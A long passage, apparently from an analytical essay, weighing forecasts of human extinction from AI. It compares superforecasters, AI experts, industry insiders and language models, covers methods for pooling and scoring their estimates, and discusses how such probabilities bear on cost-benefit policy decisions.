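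Under the plaintiffs' theory, the companies also had a selfish motive, because rivals that agree to slow down together can spend less on research and keep their places in the market. If so, the call was in the companies' interest after all, and the lawsuit was a risk worth taking for a business as large as Anthropic's. The plaintiffs don't argue that the danger is imaginary, and their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between the companies were left to govern its safety.

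Signing the July statement carried little risk for employees whose companies' leaders supported it. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down at the time, and a policy specialist who had talked to many of them told Nolan that they didn't want a pause. OpenAI helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

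The companies' actions are better evidence than the statements they have signed. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, a real setback in a close race. Admitting outside evaluators was the only step in Amodei's September plan that Anthropic committed to take on its own. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI. Amodei had written that this process must be pursued "very carefully, if at all".

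The fact that Anthropic keeps building AI is weak evidence that nobody there believes the warnings, because a believer who expects less careful rivals to carry on regardless may also keep building. If 90% of believers and 99% of non-believers would keep building, the fact that a company does so lowers the odds that it is sincere by only about 9%. Lobbying is better evidence of what a company believes, because it can accept an audit without falling behind if its rivals must accept one too. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, has pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states. Those efforts are equally hard to reconcile with the theory that OpenAI wants regulation to burden its rivals and with its leaders' professed alarm.

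Outside evaluators could eventually make some of this guesswork unnecessary. Amodei's plan would give them the same kind of ongoing access that employees have, including to how models are trained, and Anthropic had begun working with some by November 2026. They would know much of what insiders know without owning shares in the company, although they would still depend on it for access. Nobody has yet published probability estimates from people in that position.

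## The case for combining the sources or using none

Superforecasters earned their accuracy scores by forecasting ordinary events, few AI experts have such scores, and industry insiders have a stake in the answer. Someone who finds the case for each group weak can combine their estimates or use none of them instead of choosing one group.

### Using no number

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should leave these estimates out of their decisions. They don't object to forecasting extinction as research, or to companies using such forecasts privately. But they argue that a government that stops developers from releasing AI models openly owes those developers a reason, unlike someone offering odds on a horse race. If the policy rests on a probability, the forecaster has to supply that reason.

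Forecasters can base a probability on similar past cases, which they call a reference class. An insurer, for example, prices a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers, and a different choice of class might change the answer by 20%. Tetlock has defended the method even for events that look unique. Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015 could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is much less like anything on record than such events are. People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend line through the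 deaths AI has already caused would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to today's technology.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust would ruin the world's harvests. The nearest equivalents for AI are estimates of how much computing power a human-level system needs, based on guesses about the brain. Those guesses are much less reliable than the physics of asteroids, and they don't address whether people could control such a system.

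That leaves the forecaster's judgement, which people might trust because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why a record can't help here. One forecaster always states the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never goes below 1%, so she gives 1% to things with a one-in-a-million chance. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%, it would take about a trillion questions to identify the better forecaster from their Brier scores with 95% reliability. Answering the same questions would reduce that to roughly 100,000, because luck would then affect both scores alike, but the 2022 tournament had 172.

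Sempere's example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year shows that underestimates can also go unnoticed for a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately set such errors aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must justify a law, but it makes their essay a one-sided guide to the size of the risk.

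The tournament's own designers have raised similar doubts about method. Tetlock and two colleagues wrote in March 2022 that forecasting tournaments fit existential risk badly, since feedback is slow and good proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find. The AI experts' estimates also varied widely, with a quarter putting extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor think the figures mostly reflect how much each group worries about AI. If a government insists on using one of them, they would choose the superforecasters'. They believe research has shown that trained forecasters beat domain experts, though the comparisons made so far don't establish that.

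### The probability inside a decision

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that policymakers rely on forecasts whether or not anyone writes them down. Holding a congressional hearing on AI risk implies that the risk is large enough to matter, though the speakers rarely say how large they think it is. Economists have surveyed professional forecasters about inflation since the 1960s, and Karger wants a similar record for existential risks, so that people can at least say where they disagree.

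His point can be put in figures. Take again a policy that costs $100 billion and removes a hundredth of the extinction risk, and a government willing to pay $100,000 to save a life. The policy breaks even when

p × 8 billion × 0.01 × $100,000 = $100 billion

which gives p = 1.25%. If the government rejects the policy on grounds of cost, it is acting as though the risk is below 1.25%, even if no minister has ever named a figure.

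Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a number implied by a policy isn't a belief, and that a free country leaves people alone until someone gives an adequate reason to interfere. This is a good argument against a ban on open models. It gives less guidance on how much public money to spend on safety research, because any budget, even zero, is a choice.

Their own advice also depends on forecasts. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk". A reader commented on the essay that anyone who thinks the risk is unknowable can hardly know that restrictions would increase it. The same reader questioned their test for good policies, which should suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and asked why policies shouldn't also have to do good if the risk is high. A government that required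 only that policies do good if the risk is negligible would spend about as much on preventing extinction as one that believed the probability was zero.

Another reader argued that AI risk has no natural baseline against which an analyst could measure a policy's effect, a problem that better forecasters wouldn't solve. For an asteroid, the baseline is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no equivalent because companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development.

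Karger agrees with the critics about explanations. He cited research by Michael Horowitz and others on why US intelligence agencies left crowd forecasts out of their reports even though the forecasts were accurate. Staff had little to gain by taking part, and decision-makers wanted to examine the reasons behind a forecast and were unwilling to act on a number alone.

### How the question is asked

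When the tournament's organisers surveyed the public, they found a further reason for doubt. Asked for percentages, the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. The researchers then went back to the same people with about ten examples of known probabilities, including the chance of a coin landing tails (1 in 2), of dying by lightning (1 in 300,000) and of a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents had to complete the phrase "1 in X". Their medians fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI. (The two figures that Grace and colleagues mention, 5% and 1 in 15 million, are therefore for extinction from any cause and not from AI alone.)

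For AI, the estimate fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. With 8 billion people, that lowers expected deaths from 160 million to about 270.

The format and the examples changed together, so this experiment can't separate their effects. A follow-up suggests that the examples mattered, because when the researchers removed the lowest ones, several respondents chose the lowest remaining example. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list, and an answer of 2% may have meant much the same when the question asked for a percentage. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered about 15% as an optimist's estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. This suggests that even well-informed people attach very different meanings to the same number.

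Giving people examples can also improve their answers. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true chance of about 1 in 50,000. One person's guess is weak evidence, but Karger's colleague Pavel Atanasov has begun testing the idea on questions with known answers. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that people estimate small probabilities more accurately when asked in some ways than in others.

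By September 2024 the researchers had not repeated the wording experiment with experts or superforecasters. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee predicted that the effect would be smaller for both groups, because most of the experts already had well-considered opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that a much smaller effect would still matter. If the new format cut the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% only a thousandfold, the result would be about 1 in 260,000.

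The experts may also have been influenced by earlier estimates, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven previous forecasts, four of which were 5%, and the AI experts' median before any discussion was about 6%. One participant suspected that others saw Ord's 10% as the "doomer" position and didn't want to go above it. If so, the list lowered some estimates and may have raised others. But superforecasters had the same material and began at about 0.5%, so anchoring can explain the gap between the groups only if experts are much more susceptible to it.

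The problem could get worse in later tournaments. Under reciprocal scoring, the published medians are now an obvious guess at what other forecasters will say. Narayanan and Kapoor expect future forecasters to start from those figures and adjust them slightly, so similar medians in a repeat tournament would only weakly confirm the first results.

### Conclusions that hold at both numbers

Karger responds by keeping the numbers but relying only on conclusions that are the same at 0.3% and 3%. If a government still values a life at $100,000, it should pay at most p × $8 trillion for the policy that removes a hundredth of the risk, where p is the estimated risk.

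| Source of the estimate | Chance of AI extinction by 2100 | Most the policy is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | $30 billion |
| AI experts | 3% | $240 billion |
| Public, asked for a percentage | 2% | $160 billion |
| Public, asked for "1 in X" | 1 in 30 million | $270,000 |

By both the superforecasters' and the experts' figures, the policy is worth having at $10 billion and too expensive at $500 billion. The choice between their figures affects the government's decision only if the price is between $30 billion and $240 billion. At other prices, the government can use this method to decide without resolving the dispute.

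Karger warns, however, that the truth may lie outside the range, because he sees reasons why both groups could be too high and reasons why both could be too low. Widening the range to allow for this makes the method much less useful. If the range runs from 1 in 30 million to 25%, no version of the policy that costs more than $270,000 passes the test, yet the government can't dismiss even a version that costs $2 trillion. A range that is certain to contain the truth supports almost no firm conclusions, so someone has to decide which estimates are credible enough to include, which is a milder form of choosing a source.

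Karger also raises the possibility that people who disagree about the risk could still agree about what to do, for instance about making AI companies liable for harm.

### Two ways to average

A government that has to decide about a $100 billion policy needs a single number, and it can get one by averaging. A linear pool is a weighted average of the probabilities themselves. A log-odds pool is a weighted average of the logarithms of the odds, turned back into a probability. With weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1:

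- linear pool: P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂
- log-odds pool: log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = w₁ log(p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)) + w₂ log(p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂))

The tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% correspond to odds of 0.0038 and 0.0309. With equal weights, the linear pool is 1.69%, and the log-odds pool, which is the geometric mean of odds that Samotsvety used, gives odds of 0.0109, or about 1.07%. The table also shows the results when the superforecasters are weighted 3 to 1 (the odds Clancy gave for pathogens) and when a third person is added with a weight of 5%.

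| Weights | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 3 to 1 for superforecasters | 1.04% | 0.64% |
| 3 to 1, plus 5% for someone who says 25% | 2.23% | 0.78% |
| 3 to 1, plus 5% for someone who says one in a billion | 0.98% | 0.29% |

*Average probabilities, not log odds* poses the problem with two experts, one of whom says 1% and the other 10%, and a listener who knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which of them to trust. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the log-odds pool about 3.2%. For a listener in that position, the linear pool follows from the way expected values work. If the superforecasters are right with probability w, and otherwise the experts are, then

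expected deaths = w × 0.0038 × 8 billion + (1 − w) × 0.03 × 8 billion

which is the linear pool multiplied by the population. With w at one half, the total is 135 million. The log-odds pool would give 86 million, more than a third too low for someone who really thinks the two groups are equally likely to be right. A more extreme case makes the reason plainer. Two engineers inspect a bridge, and one gives it a 50% chance of collapsing under the next lorry while the other says one in a trillion. The log-odds pool is about one in a million, which sounds safe. But a driver who thinks either engineer may be right faces a 25% chance of a collapse, and should find another road.

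Many forecasters still prefer the log-odds pool, which has beaten the plain average on large sets of questions with known answers. It suits a crowd whose members each hold some of the evidence, so that nobody is simply right or wrong. The superforecasters and experts are more like the two engineers, because they had months to share their evidence and still held incompatible views. The linear pool is therefore the better choice for a cost-benefit calculation, although Karger doubts that anyone can make the assumption it requires, which is that one of the groups is right.

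The highest estimate dominates a linear pool, as it did with Clancy's figures for pathogens. With equal weights, the experts contribute 1.5 of the 1.69 percentage points. In the table's third row, allowing a 5% chance that a 25% estimate is right more than doubles the total. In a log-odds pool, one very low estimate pulls the result down, and an estimate of exactly zero, which some tournament participants gave, makes it zero.

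Adding the insiders makes the problem worse. Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within ten years implies at least 10% by 2100. If superforecasters, AI experts and Hubinger are weighted equally, the linear pool is about 4.5%, and three-quarters of that comes from Hubinger, a single employee of one company.

Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite loss should outweigh everything else. Anyone can raise a linear pool, which is a weighted average of the estimates, by adding a more alarming source. Giving extreme estimates less weight guards against this. An estimate of 30% contributes as much as one of 3% if it gets a tenth of the weight, and it should get even less if it is more than ten times harder to believe. Whoever combines the estimates has to judge how believable each one is, because the formula doesn't determine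 that.

### Weights from test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, devised a way to set the weights by testing the experts. Each expert answers seed questions about quantities, such as a cost or a date. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the expert doesn't. For each question, the expert gives a low figure that they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle figure it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high figure it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

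Over 20 questions, about two true values should fall outside the range between a calibrated expert's lowest and highest estimates. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert being scored by chance, and it drops steeply as misses increase. The figures below assume that the misses are split evenly above and below the range, and that the other true values are split evenly above and below the middle estimate.

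| True values outside the range, of 20 | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 0.000001 |

Calibration alone would reward an expert who gave enormous ranges, so Cooke multiplies it by a score for informativeness, which is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. An expert with six misses who is twice as informative as a perfectly calibrated colleague gets a weight of about 0.2 against the colleague's 1, or 17% of their combined weight. Anyone whose calibration is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight. The analyst then takes a weighted average of the experts' answers to the real question (a linear pool).

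The method needs seed questions that resemble the real one. An analyst assessing a volcano's hazards can take them from earlier eruptions. For AI, they might be about the cost of training runs or the dates when models pass certain tests, but these would measure knowledge of AI progress, not of whether humanity could keep control of a hostile system. The tournament's resolved questions have the same limitation. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them, so performance weights for the two groups would probably be nearly equal and give an estimate near 1.69%. That would be better than guessing the weights if accuracy on such questions carries over to forecasts of extinction.

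### Asking language models

Language models can cheaply supply more estimates to combine. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the main extinction question from Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, five times at each reasoning setting. The models' answers varied much less than those of the surveyed researchers.

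| | AI researchers (1,321) | Language models (241) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |

The 241 models' agreement on 10% is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 people who had reached that figure separately, because developers train the models on overlapping collections of human writing. The models are more like the followers in Goldman's example, who believe whatever the first expert believes. When the errors in n answers have an average correlation of r, the answers provide about as much evidence as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. If r were 0.5, the 241 models' answers would count as about two independent answers.

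Kauk, too, thinks the models' answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and their training data may have included the question and its published answers. They did not simply repeat the survey's median, but probably gave a rough average of what people have written about the risk, adjusted by the training that companies use to shape a model's opinions. Pooling that average with the estimates of superforecasters and experts would count both groups twice. It would also give more influence to insiders, who decide how to train the models.

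Estimates did rise with a model's price, from 7.0% for a typical model at $0.03 per million input tokens (the fragments of text a model reads) to 13.2% for one at $16. More expensive models tend to be more capable, and Kauk raises the possibility that they have begun to understand what they can do, which would give their estimates a basis that human writing lacks. But a more capable model may also have absorbed more of the literature on AI risk, much of it by worried people. One way to find out would be to train a model without any published estimates and check whether its estimate is still 10%.

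## Does short-range accuracy carry over to long-range risk?

Cooke's weights and the case for superforecasters both rest on the assumption that people who are accurate about questions with known answers will also be accurate about the chance of extinction. The organisers of the 2022 tournament included short-range questions partly to test this. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had resolved, covering AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture.

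### The 38 resolved questions

The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual scores spread around the average), which was not statistically significant. In a race of 100 runners, that is roughly the gap between 50th place and 43rd. Educated members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations behind the median participant, which would put them in about 97th place.

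Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing a group would have. The median was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which is more than five times the gap between groups.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast did slightly better than the "no change" rule but no better than the trend. Someone planning for next year's solar capacity could therefore have extended the trend instead of hiring forecasters. Extinction has no trend to extend, so the test provides little evidence that either group has the skill needed to forecast it.

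The Institute also divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-range accuracy therefore doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe a high estimate or a low one.

A weak link could still exist. With 38 questions, luck accounts for much of the difference between people's scores, which makes correlations harder to see. If luck accounted for three-quarters of the variation, a real correlation of 0.25 between skill and views on risk would show up as about 0.13, too small to detect among 169 people. The result is good evidence against a strong link, such as nearly all skilled forecasters being unworried.

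### What the forecasters expected of AI

The groups nearly tied over all 38 questions but differed on AI. Four questions asked how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the result that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
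| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to postgraduate level) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. Jacob Steinhardt (2023) describes an early sign of this in *AI forecasting two years in*. In July 2022, a model called Minerva raised the record on the MATH benchmark from 7% to 50%. In their first forecasts, made around that time, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55%. Steinhardt concedes the experts may have looked better simply because they had heard about Minerva before their forecasts were due.

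Forecasters can do much better on questions like these if they learn results early. In the comments on Steinhardt's post, a tournament participant recalled staying out of the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result months before the public did. Such knowledge improves a forecast for 2024 but doesn't make anyone better at forecasting 2100.

The climate questions are another reason for caution about the experts' lead. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster expected $4.50, and the actual price was $7.50. Experts also expected machines to be capturing 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year, against 0.32 million for superforecasters and an actual 0.01 million. In both AI and climate technology, experts predicted faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did,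 which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

### Four surprises or one

Each ratio in the table is a likelihood ratio, by which someone deciding which group to believe should multiply their odds, as in Goldman's example of the two experts. If the four results were independent, all four ratios would apply:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

Someone who started with Clancy's odds for pathogens, 3 to 1 in favor of the superforecasters, would end at about 22 to 1 in favor of the experts, which would be nearly conclusive.

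But the four results were not independent, because they all depended on how fast language models improved. A forecaster who expected slow improvement would have been wrong on all four for the same reason. According to Steinhardt, GPT-4 set the MMLU record in 2023, and a version of it with extra training set the MATH record. Better language models also improved at reading long texts, and systems built on them later reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad.

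A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose AI progress could be either fast or slow, and each of the four results had an 80% chance if it was fast and a 2% chance if it was slow. A superforecaster who gives fast progress a 10% chance will then give each result 9.8%, and an expert who gives it 29% will give each result 24.6%. These are almost exactly the two groups' real averages over the four questions, 9.7% and 24.6%. The chance that all four happen comes almost entirely from the fast case:

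- superforecaster: 0.10 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 4.1%
- AI expert: 0.29 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 11.9%

The ratio is 2.9, so the four results together are hardly stronger evidence than one alone. The true ratio is probably somewhat higher, because the Olympiad result came later and needed advances that the MATH record did not, but it is still much closer to 3 than to 65. A ratio of 3 to 1 brings the person who began by favouring the superforecasters to even odds.

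Those odds are about who better understands the pace of AI. None of the 38 questions tested whether a powerful AI would act against people, or whether people could stop it. In the earlier three-step example, a superforecaster persuaded by the benchmark results might raise their estimate of the chance that powerful AI is built from 30% to the expert's 90%. Their estimate of extinction would then rise from 0.3% to 0.9%. That is a large change for a cost-benefit calculation, but the new estimate is still only a third of the expert's 2.7%.

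### Forecasts of AI since the tournament

Later forecasts have mostly been too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast too low as a member of the LEAP panel in August 2025, when he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026.

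Forecasts one year ahead have sometimes been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%. But its median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 percentage points too low.

No group's forecasts of AI mathematics look good now. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance in a mathematics contest for schoolchildren by the time it achieved one. Todd reports that the median AI researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of the Millennium Prize class in about 2054. OpenAI's model solved one in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician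 just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs, and that independent mathematicians confirmed every step with several checking programs.

Superforecasters have since changed their minds about how fast AI will progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a LEAP survey from April and May 2026, which defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. Superforecasters and experts both gave this an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. If it does, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Superforecasters also expect AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80% success rate in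 2028, while experts expect this in 2030.

Even these forecasts may be too cautious. Experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete 3.4-hour tasks at that success rate, and superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR had already measured Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

### Forecasts that ran for 25 years

All these tests cover a few years at most. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scores forecasts made up to 25 years ahead, which Tetlock had collected as a sideline to his original study of experts. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether particular borders would change through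 secession, war or negotiation.

The team chose these subjects because they change slowly. Nobody can name the American president 25 years ahead, but a specialist might know which governments have the motive and the engineers to build a bomb. The team left out countries such as Iceland, which would have made the test too easy. Of the 25-year nuclear forecasts, 12% concerned a country that did acquire nuclear weapons (India, Pakistan or North Korea), and the border changed in 23% of the border questions.

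The table shows average Brier scores, for which lower is better. "No change" is the score for forecasting 0% every time. "Base rate" is the score for forecasting the overall frequency of change for every country, which a forecaster could have known only in hindsight.

| Subject | Years ahead | Experts | Non-experts | No change | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
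| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts covered longer periods, and it fell about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear questions. At 25 years, forecasts about borders were only slightly better than the base rate, while the nuclear experts' error was still half the base rate's. Tetlock and colleagues extended the curves and estimated that after a little more than 50 years, border forecasts would be no better than saying 50% every time. The nuclear experts would still beat that very low standard after a century. These projections are weak evidence because each curve has only three points.

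Experts beat generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting border changes. In 25-year nuclear forecasts, experts gave countries that went nuclear an average chance of 72% and countries that didn't 9%, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. The experts were therefore not just predicting danger everywhere. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that experts did better on nuclear weapons because of the science behind the subject, since engineers know what it takes to build a bomb, while political scientists have no comparable theory of why states break up.

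An AI catastrophe has elements of both subjects. Whether a system could design a pathogen or copy itself to other computers is partly an engineering question, and specialists might keep an advantage on such questions for decades. How governments would respond is more like the border questions. The study therefore gives some support for deferring to AI experts about the technology, but not about how governments would respond to it.

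The study is small, as its authors stress. The nuclear result depends on three countries and 15 self-classified experts, and participants spent about a minute on each country. The generalists were highly educated, but Tetlock had not yet identified superforecasters, who might have been harder to beat.

The answer scale is a more serious problem for estimating extinction risk. Participants could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round down to zero if the chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of all answers were zero. On that scale, the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% would both have been zero.

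### Why small probabilities can hardly be scored

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Here the specialists in nuclear proliferation were less worried than the non-experts, giving an average of 5% for the next ten years against 13%. No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists scored better. Tetlock and colleagues then recalculated the scores as if a nuclear war had happened before 2007. The specialists' Brier score became 0.85 and the non-experts' 0.73, so a single event would have reversed the ranking.

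The actual history is weak evidence of how dangerous those years were. If the true risk had been 5% a year, the world would still have had a 28% chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war. The specialists' better score doesn't help us choose between the longer forecasts, because the two groups nearly agreed. For the next hundred years, specialists said 40% and non-experts 42%.

Suppose one forecaster puts the risk of a disaster at 0.4% and another puts it at 3%. Finding out which is more accurate would take a long series of unrelated possible disasters, with each forecaster giving the same estimate every time.

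- Each disaster that doesn't happen favours the lower forecaster by 0.996 ÷ 0.97, or 1.027 to 1.
- Each disaster that happens favours the higher forecaster by 3 ÷ 0.4, or 7.5 to 1.

The lower forecaster needs 114 disasters in a row to fail to happen before the evidence reaches 20 to 1, and one that does happen cancels about 76 that didn't. To pick the right forecaster 95% of the time, whichever it is, a judge needs about 200 cases. Fewer than one disaster should then occur if 0.4% is correct, and about six if 3% is. (Narayanan and Kapoor's thought experiment needed 100,000 questions because their two forecasters disagreed only about events with a chance below 1%.)

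Forecasts of house fires could easily be tested on two hundred cases, but human extinction from AI by 2100 is a single case. If humanity survives, the evidence will favour the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% over the experts' 3% by 1.027 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely to be right should then raise their confidence in the superforecasters' estimate from 50% to 50.7%. Counting each year of survival separately doesn't strengthen the evidence, because the yearly ratios multiply to the same 1.027.

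Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes with the logarithmic rule instead. The score is −ln(f) if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't, where f is the forecast and a lower score is again better. If a disaster occurs, a forecast of 0.38% scores 5.6 and one of 3% scores 3.5, while their Brier scores are almost the same (0.99 and 0.94). A forecaster who expects to be scored by the logarithmic rule therefore has a strong reason not to round a small risk down to zero. But if the disaster doesn't occur, the scores are 0.004 and 0.03, and the judge still knows very little about which forecast was better.

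The team also proposes testing people on simulations of things like battlefields and financial markets. Researchers can run a simulation thousands of times to learn the true probability of a rare collapse, so they could check whether a forecaster who says 0.4% estimates such small probabilities well. This would measure skill in forecasting rare events in general, not AI takeover specifically, because a simulation of AI takeover would only reflect its designers' assumptions.

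Replacing human forecasters with AI doesn't solve this problem. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of question.

### What resolves in 2030

The next group of the tournament's questions resolves in 2030. Among other things, they cover:

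- whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that artificial general intelligence exists, to which superforecasters gave 1% and experts 9%
- the date of the first publicly known advanced AI
- US spending on computer research, and the share of US output that comes from software and information services
- the share of people in rich countries who are in the labour force
- global temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, carbon capture from the air, and the share of electricity from sun and wind
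- international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths, of which both groups expected about two
- the use of nuclear weapons with significant casualties

A yes on the Bostrom question would be the strongest evidence in either direction about the pace of AI, favouring the experts by 9 to 1. Without a yes, the result would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 ÷ 0.91). The result also depends on one man's opinion of what counts as general intelligence.

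The forecasts of AI catastrophe by 2030 will also resolve, but we will probably learn almost nothing from them about which group is more accurate. The median forecast was 0.01% among superforecasters and 0.35% among AI experts, so if no catastrophe happens, the odds in favour of the superforecasters rise by only about a third of one per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the 2030 results to check again whether accurate forecasters hold distinctive views on existential risk, this time using forecasts made about eight years ahead. LEAP may provide an answer sooner. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Institute says it will identify the panellists who were most accurate about AI benchmarks and see what they believe about other topics. That would be a more relevant test than the 38 questions, because it would separate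 people who foresaw the speed of AI progress from those who were accurate only on other subjects, such as the price of hydrogen.

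## What superforecasters and experts disagree about

Scores on short-range forecasts don't show which group to believe about extinction, so it helps to know why they disagree. If experts give higher estimates because they know something superforecasters don't, a policymaker should side with the experts, and the gap should close once the superforecasters learn it. If both groups know the same things but start from different assumptions about how the world works, more information will narrow the gap much less, and the policymaker will have to judge the assumptions.

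### Eight weeks of structured argument

Rosenberg and colleagues designed their 2023 study partly to separate these explanations. It brought together 22 people in April and May. Eleven were sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had all put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had explained their forecasts well. The other eleven, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and several had strong public records of forecasting short-range questions.

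The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The sceptics first read a set of texts on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and the two tried to summarise each other's beliefs. They continued the debate in an online forum.

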